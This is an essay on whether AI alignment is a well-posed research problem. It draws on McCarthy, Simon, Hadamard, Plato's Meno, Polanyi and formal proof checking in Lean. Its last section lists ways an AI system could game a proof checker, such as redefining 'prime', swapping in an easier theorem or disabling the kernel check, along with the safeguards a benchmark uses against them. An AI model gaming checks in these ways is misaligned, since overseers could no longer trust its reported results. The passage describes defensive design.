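# Is AI alignment a well-posed research problem? The paradox of inquiry and the automation of alignment research

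## What makes a research problem well posed?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend, or as human values require. Researchers define it in several ways, and the definitions do not all describe the same goal. AI companies now hope to pass much of this work to AI systems, with people setting the goals or judging the results, an approach usually called automated alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's aims. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that safety research has to keep pace as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Some people expect a breakthrough, but Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt progress on alignment would match progress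 in AI's other abilities. Either way, AI systems will return far more proposed answers than people can examine one by one. Whoever gives them a problem therefore needs to state it so that good answers can be told from bad ones, and it is an open question whether anyone can state alignment that way.

### A test for proposed answers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave an early definition of a well-defined problem in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, which he wrote in 1952 and published in 1956. According to McCarthy, a problem is well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject an incorrect one or run forever. The definition doesn't require a method for finding a solution, so a person can understand a problem completely and have no idea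 how to solve it.

Any mechanical test can run on a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. This let McCarthy put every well-defined problem into one form. If f(n) is what the machine computes from the number n, solving the problem means finding an n for which f(n) equals some required value r, which is called inverting f. For example, factoring 91 means finding inputs, such as 7 and 13, whose product is 91. Searching for a proof also fits this form. In that case, f takes a candidate proof and returns 1 if every step is valid, and the task is to find an input for which f returns 1.

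Given a test for solutions, a machine can always search by trying every candidate. Because the test may never finish on some wrong candidates, the machine has to alternate among them, running a few steps of the test on each before returning to earlier ones. It will find a solution if one exists. If none exists, it will run forever, and no general procedure can tell in advance which will happen. McCarthy compared this method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky called well-defined problems "trivial" in the sense that such a search can solve them, then gave figures to show how impractical it can be. A full search of checkers involves some 10^40 move choices, and a full search of chess some 10^120, which would take impossibly long even for a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy.

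Minsky also considered problems that have no test for a right answer, only a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator does not make a problem well defined, because it does not set a goal. But if its choices are consistent (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), we can still define progress and tell the machine to do its best in the time allowed.

Both situations occur in automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied AI agents that had to find training methods to reduce one failing at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). A separate program scored every method on several benchmarks, which people had chosen or built. A perfect score was possible in principle, so the agents had a definite target.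 Chen and colleagues picked these failings partly because such scores exist for them, and set aside tasks without them, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. But a benchmark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, and a perfect score on a deception benchmark would not prove that a model never deceives.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a programme of automated alignment research would have to deliver an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly working against its developers. There is no known correct answer to check that estimate against.

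McCarthy accepted that some questions worth asking have no test. His example is a question whose answers are more or less satisfactory, with no way to decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be better. A test makes it possible to know when to stop searching, but McCarthy added in a 1982 commentary that even in 1952 the approach had not seemed promising, because a machine that works backwards from the test uses no knowledge of the subject.

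### Simon's six conditions

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who also helped to found AI research, wanted to know whether problems without a clear structure lie beyond the reach of problem-solving programs. To find out, Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected the demands that people make of a well-structured problem. He thought a formal definition impossible, and held only that a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these conditions:

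1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. There is a "problem space", a representation that covers the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. The representation also covers the moves between states, both the legal ones and those that a solver might merely consider.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into such a representation.
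5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

McCarthy's test is the first condition. The other five describe how much of the solver's surroundings someone must specify in advance. Simon found, surprisingly, that even the best-defined problems do not meet all six. One example is proving a theorem in formal logic. A program can check the proof, and there is no outside world to misjudge, but people who prove theorems also draw on analogies, models and reasoning about the logical system from outside it. The fourth condition rules these out unless someone has specified them in advance.

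Chess is less well structured. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose the game. A move in a real game also cannot be taken back, and the opponent's unforeseen reply gives the player a new problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured when a player considers a single move but ill structured over the whole game.

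Designing a house is nearer the other end. The architect begins with no criterion for a finished design and no limit on materials or forms, and drawings and models predict only some of what the building will do. Simon's example is Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked, presumably against his intentions. The architect still makes progress by dividing the house into floor plan and structure, then the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities. Eventually this produces tasks that an engineer can solve and check, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Along the way, the architect picks up new requirements from memory, reference books, specialists and the client.

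Simon inferred that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and a matter of degree. It also depends on the solver, since a computation that is practical for one machine is impractical for another. On his view, the world hardly ever presents anyone with a well-structured problem, and people give structure to ill-structured ones before a solver can start.

He acknowledged that someone who solves the parts of a problem separately tends to neglect the connections between them, and that a late decision can undo an early one. The finished design may pass every test applied at the end but violate a requirement it met halfway through, and some requirements never occur to anyone. The same can happen in an alignment programme that divides its subject into testable pieces. Passing all the tests solves the problem only if the list of tests is complete, and no test on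 the list can check whether it is.

In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992), the cognitive scientist Vinod Goel argued that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ in kind, not only in degree. The rules of a puzzle or game define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. A client's wishes are negotiable, and an architect who persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one is still doing design. Goel also compared recordings of three professional designers thinking aloud as they worked on a brief with recordings of two students replacing letters with digits so that DONALD plus GERALD equals ROBERT. Explicit deduction produced 41 per cent of the students' statements and 1.3 per cent of the designers'.

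Five people are too few to put much weight on those percentages. Goel's main point does not depend on them, however. In a puzzle the problem statement fixes when the solver is done, whereas a designer decides when to stop, on the basis of taste, professional standards and what the client seems to expect. Goel and Pirolli (1989), in *Motivating the Notion of Generic Design within Information-Processing Theory*, had already listed related features of design work. Answers are better or worse and never simply right, feedback from the world comes hours or months late, and every wrong action costs something. (The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called social problems of this sort "wicked".)

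Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed four decades of research and agreed with Simon that the same principles of problem solving apply to well-structured and ill-structured problems, although they apply differently as problems become less structured. I see no real contradiction between Simon and Goel, because Simon's claim is about how problems are solved and Goel's is about where the criterion comes from. Goel's claim is more pressing for anyone who plans to delegate research, because an AI agent that takes over the architect's job also decides when the client ought to be satisfied.

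### Hadamard and small changes

Mathematicians use "well posed" in a narrower sense that goes back to Jacques Hadamard (1865–1963). A problem is well posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if it changes little when the data change little. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Well posed problem* defines the last condition exactly. For every tolerance ε on the solution, there must be a tolerance δ on the data such that any two sets of data less than δ apart have solutions less than ε apart. A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill posed.

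A pair of equations shows what the last condition guards against:

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2.001

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. Now suppose 2.001 was a measurement and a second instrument reads 2.002. The subtraction then leaves 0.001y = 0.002, so y = 2 and x = 0. A change of one part in two thousand moves the answer from (1, 1) to (0, 2). In general, if c is the number on the right of the second equation, then y = 1000(c − 2), so any error in c produces an error a thousand times larger in both x and y. The equations describe two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.

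Strictly speaking, this pair of equations meets Hadamard's conditions. There is always exactly one solution, and keeping the error in c below a thousandth of ε keeps the errors in x and y below ε. The trouble is practical, and Wikipedia's *Well-posed problem* makes the same distinction between a problem that is continuous in theory and a calculation that is unstable at finite precision. Small changes to the other numbers, though, do break the conditions. With 1 in place of 1.001, the equations require x + y to be both 2 and 2.001, which is impossible. With 2 in place of 2.001 as well, every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 is a solution.

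A standard example of an ill-posed problem in physics is working out the temperatures along a metal bar an hour ago from its temperatures now. Heat flow evens out differences, so very different past temperatures lead to almost the same present ones, and a tiny error in today's readings can make the estimate of the past very wrong. Predicting the bar's temperatures an hour ahead is well posed.

Hadamard wrote his conditions for equations, but with some adjustment they also apply to research goals. Two people who write down nearly the same goal should get nearly the same solution. If slightly rewording "the system does what its users want" would lead to a very different system, the solution depends on details of wording that the author never meant to be decisive. Uniqueness needs more adjustment, since a theorem may have dozens of proofs and any one of them settles it. Multiple answers are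 a defect only when they are incompatible and the problem statement gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Ill posed, hard and unsolvable

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (28 = 5 + 23, for example), is hard to settle, but it is as well posed as a problem can be. Mathematicians have looked for a proof since the eighteenth century and have always known what would settle the question. A single even number with no such pair would refute the conjecture, and checking any one number takes a finite amount of arithmetic. A proof would establish it, and a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a sufficiently exact language.

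The halting problem asks for a program that can take any program and its input and always answer correctly whether that program will eventually stop. No such program exists. Suppose one did, and call it H. Then somebody could write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when run on its own text. D runs forever if H answers that P stops, and stops if H answers that P runs forever. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) used similar reasoning to show that David Hilbert's decision problem, which asked for a mechanical method to decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable, has no solution either.

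It is clear what would count as a solution to these questions, and the argument proves that none exists. The argument rules out only a general method, so it can still be easy to see whether a particular program stops, and for many programs it is. Under Hadamard's first condition, a problem without a solution is ill posed. McCarthy's definition does not require a solution to exist, which makes it more useful for deciding what to hand over to a machine, because people can check a proof of impossibility like any other proof.

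What extra effort can achieve depends on whether a problem is hard, impossible or ill posed. More researchers or stronger AI systems may eventually solve a hard problem. If a problem has no general solution, it makes sense to look for a partial one, such as a method that covers a restricted class of programs. Extra effort on an ill-posed problem produces more candidate solutions but no way to choose among them. An ill-posed problem need not be difficult. For example, "design a good house" is ill posed, but architects do it routinely. The claims that alignment is hard, that it is impossible and that it is ill posed are therefore separate, and each needs its own evidence.

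### Four questions to put to a research problem

- Is there a solution test, a procedure that says of any proposed answer whether it solves the problem? A ranking of attempts is useful, but it does not meet this requirement.
- Can people apply the test before harm is done? Trying every candidate in order makes sense only if a wrong candidate costs nothing but time. An architect may learn about the roof from the first heavy rain, and the owner can have it repaired. If the only way to test a powerful AI system is to release it and watch, the result may come too late to be of use.
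- Is the answer unique? Where several answers pass, they should at least be compatible with one another, and a small change in how someone words the problem should not swap one answer for a very different one.
- Do the people concerned agree on the goal? Goel's architect and client can sit down and renegotiate. For an AI system the client might be the company that built it, the people who use it, or everyone its actions affect.

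## What is the paradox of inquiry, and what answers it?

A solution test is useful only to someone who does not yet have the solution. The paradox of inquiry, or Meno's paradox, is an argument in Plato's dialogue *Meno* (around 385 BC) that nobody could ever be in a position to use one. According to the argument, people who know what they are looking for have no need to look, and people who do not know could not recognise it when they found it. The conclusion must be false, because people do find things out, but philosophers still disagree about which step is wrong.

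### Meno's three questions

Meno, a young aristocrat visiting Athens, asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he cannot say, because he does not know what virtue is. Meno readily lists one virtue for men, another for women, and others for children and old people, but Socrates wants to know what they have in common. Meno then suggests the ability to rule over people, but this does not fit a child or a slave. Finally, he suggests the desire for good things and the power to get them. He has to add that one must get them justly, and since justice is a kind of virtue, he is using a part of virtue to define virtue. Confused, he compares Socrates to a torpedo fish, which stuns its prey with an electric shock.

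Socrates suggests that they look together for what virtue is, and Meno responds with three questions. How will Socrates search for virtue when he does not know at all what it is? Which of the things he does not know will he put forward as the thing he is looking for? And if he did find virtue, Meno asks, "how will you know that this is the thing you didn't know?" Ebrey (2014) translates and closely analyzes these questions in *Meno's Paradox in Context*.

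Socrates turns this into a dilemma, which we can write out as an argument:

1. A person either knows a thing or does not know it.
2. Those who know it have no need to search for it.
3. Those who do not know it cannot search for it, because they do not know what they will be searching for.
4. So nobody can usefully search for anything.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or show that "know" changes its meaning along the way.

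The third premise contains two difficulties. One is how to begin, since a person with nothing to go on has no reason to propose one answer over another. The other, the recognition problem, is how a searcher would know the answer on finding it. The poet Xenophanes raised this problem before Plato, writing that someone who happened to say exactly what is true would still not know it.

Gail Fine and Dominic Scott, two historians of ancient philosophy, think that Socrates' dilemma covers only the difficulty of beginning and leaves out the recognition problem. Ebrey disagrees because people search in order to find, so an argument that nobody can ever tell they have found the answer is also an argument against searching. Ebrey seems right, and the recognition problem is in any case the more serious of the two. Someone who doesn't know where to begin can start anywhere and may get lucky, but luck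 doesn't help someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Socrates calls Meno's argument "eristic". According to Ebrey, the word describes how someone uses an argument, here to win or to stop the discussion, and an eristic argument may still raise a real difficulty. Meno raises this one just as Socrates is inviting him to help with the inquiry. Some readers instead take "eristic" to mean that Socrates thought the argument was a mere trick.

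### Why definitions are harder to recognise than keys

How serious the paradox is depends on what Meno and Socrates don't know. Fine and Terence Irwin, another historian of philosophy, take "not knowing at all" to mean having a blank mind about the subject. Someone in that state could not even say what they were asking about when they asked about virtue. On this reading, the paradox would be easy to answer, because hardly anyone who asks a question knows so little.

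Ebrey objects that the phrase has already appeared at the start of the dialogue, where Socrates says that he does not know at all what virtue is. Socrates has plenty of thoughts about virtue but lacks a definition. He requires a definition to name a single thing that all virtues share and that explains why they are virtues, which is a stricter demand than picking out the right cases. In another dialogue, the *Euthyphro*, he considers the proposal that pious acts are the acts that all the gods love. The proposal would fail even if the gods all loved exactly the pious acts, because they love those acts for being pious, and their love is not what makes the acts pious.

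Socrates adds that you cannot know what a thing is like before you know what it is, or know a part of it (such as justice, a part of virtue) before you know the whole. On Ebrey's reading, these two rules make Meno's challenge so strong because they exclude the clues people normally use.

A parent trying to calm a crying baby doesn't know what will work this time, but knows what calming a baby is and what has worked before, and so has a list of things to try. People who have lost their keys can recognise them because they know what keys are. Someone looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" might pick it up and put it down again without realising. A hint, such as that it is the shiniest thing in the room, would solve the problem. But Socrates' rules do not allow such hints about virtue, because they require knowing what virtue is before knowing what it is like. Ebrey compares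 geometry to looking for lost keys, because someone looking for a proof knows the result to be proved and how geometrical proofs work, and so can recognise a proof on coming across one.

On this reading, the paradox is narrower than Socrates' dilemma suggests. It threatens the search for an explanatory definition, where the searcher would already need the answer in order to check it, but not every search. The reading depends mainly on one phrase having the same meaning in two passages, but both passages are about the same ignorance of virtue, and neither Meno nor Socrates ever claims to have no thoughts about it.

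### Doubling a square

Socrates replies with the theory of recollection, which holds that the soul is immortal and learned everything before birth, so what we call learning is remembering. Meno asks for a demonstration, and Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry.

Socrates draws a square with sides 2 feet long, so its area is 2 × 2 = 4 square feet. He asks the boy for the side of a square with twice the area, 8 square feet. The boy is sure he should double the side to 4 feet, but that gives 4 × 4 = 16 square feet, four times the original area. Since 8 lies between 4 and 16, the side must be between 2 and 4 feet, and the boy tries 3. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 square feet, which is still too much.

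Socrates asks the boy to try again, and says he may point to the line if he would rather not give a number. The boy admits that he doesn't know. The offer was a useful hint, because the side is the square root of 8, about 2.83 feet, and no fraction equals it. The boy could have kept guessing fractions, such as 2.75 (area 7.5625) and then 2.875 (area about 8.27), and come as close as he liked, but he would never have found the exact length.

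To find the line, Socrates puts four copies of the first square together to make a large one with sides of 4 feet and an area of 16 square feet. He draws a diagonal across each of the four squares so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of 2 square feet each, which makes 8. The side they were looking for is the diagonal of the first square.

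The boy did not know the answer, but he could check each guess because he knew what a square is, how to find its area and that the area had to be 8. He could therefore see that a side of 4 was too long. If "not knowing" means not having the answer, he is a counterexample to the third premise.

The lesson is less helpful for understanding how an inquiry begins. The boy proposed two wrong answers, and then Socrates, who already knew the solution, drew the diagonals. By asking whether each diagonal cuts its square in half, he gave away most of the answer, even though the boy had to agree to every step.

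The bigger difficulty is that the boy can check his answer of "3 feet" by multiplying, but if Meno says that virtue is knowledge, no procedure that he and Socrates both accept will show whether he is right. Ebrey argues that the lesson shows, even to readers who do not believe in recollection, that there must be some way to inquire. That is true of geometry. But if geometrical proofs are as recognisable as keys, as Ebrey himself holds, then the recognition problem did not arise in Socrates' example, and Meno could fairly reply that he had asked about something else.

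### Remembering the answer

Recollection may have been meant to cover the harder case too, but Socrates never explains how it would answer Meno. Ebrey offers two possible explanations. On the simpler one, everyone knows what virtue is unconsciously but not consciously. The unconscious knowledge is enough to search with, and the lack of conscious knowledge leaves something to search for, so neither half of the dilemma applies.

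On the more detailed version, the remains of past knowledge lead the searcher towards the right definition, much as someone might take the correct road through a city they visited long ago. They also let the searcher recognise the definition directly when it turns up, as one might suddenly remember a forgotten acquaintance on seeing a photograph. Someone who recognises a face in this way needs no further reason to think it is the right one.

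But people also misremember, and a false memory can be as vivid as a true one. The boy was certain that doubling the side would double the area. If his certainty had counted as recollection, the lesson would have ended with the wrong answer. He learned he was wrong by doing the multiplication. A searcher who relies on recollection alone still has to tell a real memory from a mere conviction, which is the recognition problem again. Ebrey makes much the same objection to Scott's interpretation, asking how a person could tell that unconscious knowledge was guiding them, but holds that direct recognition avoids it. That would be true only if mistakes never felt like recognition.

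Recollection also only moves the paradox back in time. If the soul learned what virtue is before birth, it did so either by searching, in which case Meno's three questions apply to that search, or in some other way, which itself needs an explanation. *The Legacy of the Meno Paradox*, a dissertation on Plato and Aristotle, also concludes that recollection is not enough to solve the paradox.

After the lesson, Socrates tells Meno that he does not altogether insist on the theory, but that he would fight for the claim that people are better, braver and less idle if they think they ought to search for what they do not know. This claim gives people a reason to keep searching, and those who do may find a method that works, but it does not explain what that method is.

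### True beliefs about virtue

Fine's answer relies on the distinction between knowledge and true belief that Socrates draws near the end of the *Meno*, and it does not require immortal souls. A person who lacks knowledge of something may still have true beliefs about it. A detective who does not know who the murderer was may have the true belief that somebody killed the victim on Tuesday with a kitchen knife. That is enough to specify whom she is looking for. If the paradox is about mental blanks, true beliefs solve it by giving the searcher a description of the target.

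If the paradox is about definitions, having true beliefs is not enough to answer it. Ebrey points out that a true belief held by luck is not a method of searching if the person cannot tell it from their false ones. Someone who happened on a correct definition once every fifty years and never recognized it would not have refuted Meno.

Ebrey also doubts that a true belief could help anyone recognise a definition. In Ebrey's example, virtue is knowledge, and I correctly believe that Jeff has virtue. This belief doesn't show me what virtue is. Correctly believing that Jeff also has knowledge isn't enough either, since he might have both by coincidence. If I correctly believed that Jeff has virtue because he has knowledge, I could recognise the right definition. But that belief contains both the definition and the explanation, and Socrates counts a true belief tied down by an account of its cause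 as knowledge, so the only belief that helps is already knowledge.

The argument works against one or two beliefs about one man, but it is weaker against many beliefs about many people. Suppose everyone agrees on which of a hundred people are virtuous, and all the virtuous ones have knowledge and none of the others do. Suppose also that some of them lose their knowledge and soon become worse people. Nobody has directly seen that knowledge makes people virtuous, but coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Scientists often accept explanations on this kind of evidence. A searcher who does the same may lack what Socrates calls knowledge but still have good reason to prefer one definition to another.

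### Knowing in one way and not in another

Aristotle mentions the *Meno* puzzle by name in the first chapter of his *Posterior Analytics*, which begins with the claim that all teaching and learning start from something the learner already knows. In his example, a student knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. When she sees that a figure drawn inside a semicircle is a triangle, she learns at the same moment that its angles add up to two right angles.

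She already knew this in one way, because it follows from a general truth she knew, but not in another, because she had never seen this triangle and didn't know it existed. According to Aristotle, there is nothing absurd in already knowing, in one way, what you are learning. It would be absurd only if you already knew it in the same way that you were learning it. The dilemma's first premise is therefore mistaken, because it treats knowing as all or nothing.

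This explains how someone who has a general rule can learn about a particular case. But Meno lacks the general rule. He can recognise particular virtuous people well enough, and he wants to know what virtue is.

Aristotle comes closer to Meno's question in the second book, when he discusses how people look for definitions. Someone may know only that thunder is a kind of noise in the clouds. This is already part of what thunder is, so the person knows what they are asking about when they ask why the noise occurs. The complete definition will include the cause. Aristotle suggests fire going out in the clouds, though we now know that lightning heats the air so fast that it expands with a bang. The partial account remains true even though his theory of the cause was wrong, so we can say that Aristotle was mistaken about thunder rather than talking about something else.

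We could start on virtue in the same way, by saying that it is whatever in people makes them act well. That leaves open how we would recognise the right account of the cause. People can study lightning and make sparks in a laboratory to learn what causes thunder, but they may disagree about whether a given person acts well at all, so they may not agree on what an account of virtue has to explain.

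### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the paradox to make an argument about science. In *The Tacit Dimension*, a book from the 1960s, he argued that scientists could not find or solve good problems without tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that they cannot put into words.

Polanyi (1962) gives good evidence that such knowledge exists. In *Tacit Knowing*, he points out that any description we can give of a friend's face probably fits millions of other people, yet we would pick out the friend at a glance. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from the British police's file of 550 slides of facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a man they suspected of being his accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking.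 Doctors and biologists who classify insects also learn to identify cases by practising under a teacher, and could not learn this from books alone.

Polanyi extends this from recognising things to looking for them. A problem is a gap among clues that point towards something unknown, and a scientist who works on it must be able to sense the solution getting nearer. If so, a person can be guided by an answer they do not yet have.

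Plato's boy is a poor example of tacit knowledge. Malik (2021) notes in *Tacit Knowing* that a person with tacit knowledge shows it somehow, as a cyclist does by staying upright, whereas the boy shows no sign of knowing about the diagonal until Socrates draws it. Before that, he gives wrong answers. If he did have hidden knowledge, he needed someone wiser to bring it out.

Fuchs could recognise his accomplice because he had met him, and medical students learn to recognise a disease from patients whose illness their teachers have already identified. In both cases somebody already had the right answer, and the skill comes from earlier contact with it. The more general difficulty is that a scientist looking for something nobody has found has had no such contact, so the skill has to carry over from similar discoveries. It may well do so, but it is hard to know in advance how far.

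Polanyi accepts that tacit judgement can be wrong. One of his examples is a room built with a skewed shape, so that a small boy in one corner looks taller than a grown man in another. Telling viewers about the illusion does not remove it, but if they tap the walls with a stick, the new clues eventually outweigh the old ones and they see the room as it is.

It also matters whether other people could put the knowledge into words. Malik describes a weak kind of tacit knowledge, which an observer can state but the person who has it cannot. For example, a physicist can write down the rules that a cyclist follows without knowing them. There may also be a strong kind that nobody could state, which is what Polanyi had in mind. If a scientist's sense of a good answer is of the weak kind, somebody could eventually turn it into an explicit test. Otherwise, a search that depends on it will always need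 people who have the skill, and others will have to take their word for the result.

### Having the test without the answer

Polanyi's version of the paradox includes the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that this version is easy to escape without appealing to tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon (1977) agreed, and in *Discussion*, a note first published in 1976, he called the premise false. Bradie had refuted it with an example but had not explained why the example worked, so Simon set out to describe the conditions under which the premise fails.

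*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) already contained the idea behind the reply. Posing a problem means describing the state of affairs one wants, and solving it means finding a series of steps that leads there. For example, "a square with an area of 8" describes the wanted state, and "draw the diagonal of the 2-foot square and build a new square on it" gives the steps. Someone who has only the description can compare it with the result of any series of steps, so they can recognise a solution that is new to them without having to remember it from a previous life.

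Suppose, for example, that we want to refute Goldbach's conjecture by finding an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. We know exactly what we are looking for, and we can test any candidate by subtracting each prime up to half its value and checking whether the result is prime. For 98, subtracting 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 leaves 96, 95, 93, 91, 87, 85 and 81, none of which is prime. Subtracting 19 leaves 79, which is prime, so 98 is not the number we want. If we had reached 47, the last prime below half of 98, without finding a pair, 98 would have refuted the conjecture.

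Neither of Meno's difficulties arises here. We can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and we would recognise the answer immediately. There is still a problem to solve, because nobody has yet found such a number or proved that there is none.

Trying the even numbers in order, like McCarthy's search through every candidate, will find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture if one exists and run forever if none does. Lynch points out in *Goldbach's Conjecture* that if the conjecture is unprovable from the usual axioms of mathematics, it must be true. More precisely, this holds if the axioms neither prove nor disprove it, because a false conjecture would have a counterexample, and working through the sums for that number would disprove it. The test lets people recognise an answer but does not show which candidates to try first.

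Polanyi may still be right about how good scientists search. Trying every candidate in order would take too long for most problems, and a scientist's sense of getting closer to a solution may shorten the search enough to finish it. Someone who can pick a face out of a crowd also has a test, though they can't write it down. But Bradie and Simon are right that searching does not, in principle, depend on tacit knowledge.

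### When the test is what people are looking for

Simon's reply convincingly resolves the paradox when a searcher has a description of the answer and can check candidates against it, as with lost keys, missing proofs and the side of a square. Searching for the test itself is different, because the searcher does not yet have a test for deciding which test is right.

This can happen even when people have a clear description. Socrates can say that he wants a single thing that explains why all virtues are virtues. But he cannot tell whether a given proposal meets this description, since a definition may seem to explain something when it does not. In the terms of Simon's 1973 list, he has a criterion but no mechanical way of applying it. The same problem can affect any research goal, perhaps including AI alignment, if people can name the goal but cannot check whether they have reached it.

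The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more radical worry. According to Epoché Magazine's *Merleau Ponty Education and the Meno Paradox*, he claimed that nobody can learn a system of concepts richer than the one they already have, because they would need the new concepts to understand what they were learning. Fodor concluded, with the linguist Noam Chomsky, that the mind must contain innate structures that experience only activates, a view fairly close to Plato's theory of recollection. The article adds that much everyday learning avoids this problem because people usually have the concepts already.

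The example of the boy in Plato's *Meno* suggests that the worry has limits even when people lack some of the concepts. He thought of lengths as numbers of feet, and no number he could name was the right one. Yet he could state, in terms he already had, the test that the square's area had to be 8 square feet. Those terms were enough to show that the answer was a length he couldn't name. This doesn't refute Fodor, because the boy could already think of a line from corner to corner. But it shows that a person can sometimes state a test before having the words for what will pass it.

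People who cannot state a test for something usually still have partial knowledge of it, especially of clear cases. Meno and Socrates do not know what virtue is, but they can agree that a brave and fair person has some of it and a cowardly cheat does not. Under Socrates' rules they can only believe these judgments, not know them, but they use them anyway. Meno's second definition, the ability to rule, fails because children and slaves can be virtuous too, which Meno and Socrates can see without a theory of virtue.

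One clear counterexample is enough to reject a definition, provided that people are more certain of the case than of the definition. No number of agreeing cases proves a definition, because, as Socrates argues in the *Euthyphro*, two definitions can pick out the same cases when only one of them explains anything. Rejecting definitions still narrows the search, just as the boy's first two attempts in the *Meno* ruled out wrong answers without giving him the right one.

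Clear cases may not settle which definition is right. Suppose one person defines virtue as knowing what is good and another defines it as a settled habit of doing good. Most people we would confidently call virtuous fit both definitions. Someone who knows what is good but is too weak to do it fits only the first. If everyone firmly agrees on whether that person is virtuous, the case decides between the definitions. If people were unsure from the start, they cannot use the case as a check. They can look for further evidence, such as which definition better explains why some people improve and others do not, or they can simply choose a definition, as lawmakers do when they set the age of adulthood. Such a choice may be sensible, but it is not a discovery that could have turned out to be wrong.

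Since Socrates and Meno cannot say what virtue is, Socrates also assumes for the sake of argument that it is knowledge, and works out what would follow. If virtue is knowledge, it can be taught, and if it can be taught, there should be teachers of it. He and Meno cannot find any. They can thus test a definition indirectly, by looking for one of its consequences in the world. The test is weak, since there might be no teachers only because nobody has yet learned how to teach virtue. Still, it makes Socrates doubt the assumption, and the dialogue ends without a definition.

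## Why do formal statements help machines do mathematics and engineering?

Simon answered Meno's paradox by arguing that people can search for a solution if they can describe it and check candidates against the description. A formal statement is a description so exact that a computer can do the checking. The search can then include thousands of attempts that nobody reads, and it can succeed even if nearly all of them are bad. This kind of checking accounts for much of the progress AI systems made in mathematics in 2025 and 2026. The systems also answered some questions that nobody had meant to ask, because the computer checks answers against the formal statement, and people sometimes write that statement incorrectly.

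### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. Goldbach's conjecture takes one line:

`theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (e : Even n) : ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n`

The brackets contain the conditions on n, ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". An AI system attempts a proof by writing lines below the statement. Lean reports the steps that fail, and the system revises them or starts again.

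Lean expands each attempt into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The system that wrote the proof can be very unreliable, because the kernel rejects any bad step. Developers can also train the system on the proofs that passed. This makes similar moves more likely, so a larger share of the next attempts succeed and the system can take on harder statements. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way.

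The idea of searching for proofs by machine is as old as AI. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956 could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, according to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). Modern systems make much better guesses as they search for proofs.

Machines can write proofs without a formal language. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former Olympiad medallists marked the proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had thought such problems too hard for AI, partly because developers could not hire enough people to grade long proofs during training.

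Formal statements help mainly by removing the bottleneck of expert marking. The First Proof project sets AI systems research problems whose solutions its contributors have kept unpublished. Its second round needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

An AI system that gets credit for every accepted file may also look for ways around the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how they guard against this. Their paper presents a benchmark from Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress. The AI system works in a sealed environment, and only the text of its proof leaves. A separate program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, then compiles the text and applies these conditions:

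- The theorem must be identical to a trusted copy, so the system cannot prove an easier theorem under the same name.
- Every definition that the theorem depends on must be unchanged. Otherwise a system could redefine "prime" and make a conjecture trivial.
- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the system cannot simply assume the result.
- The whole proof must pass the kernel again from the beginning, in case the submission switched off the kernel's check the first time.

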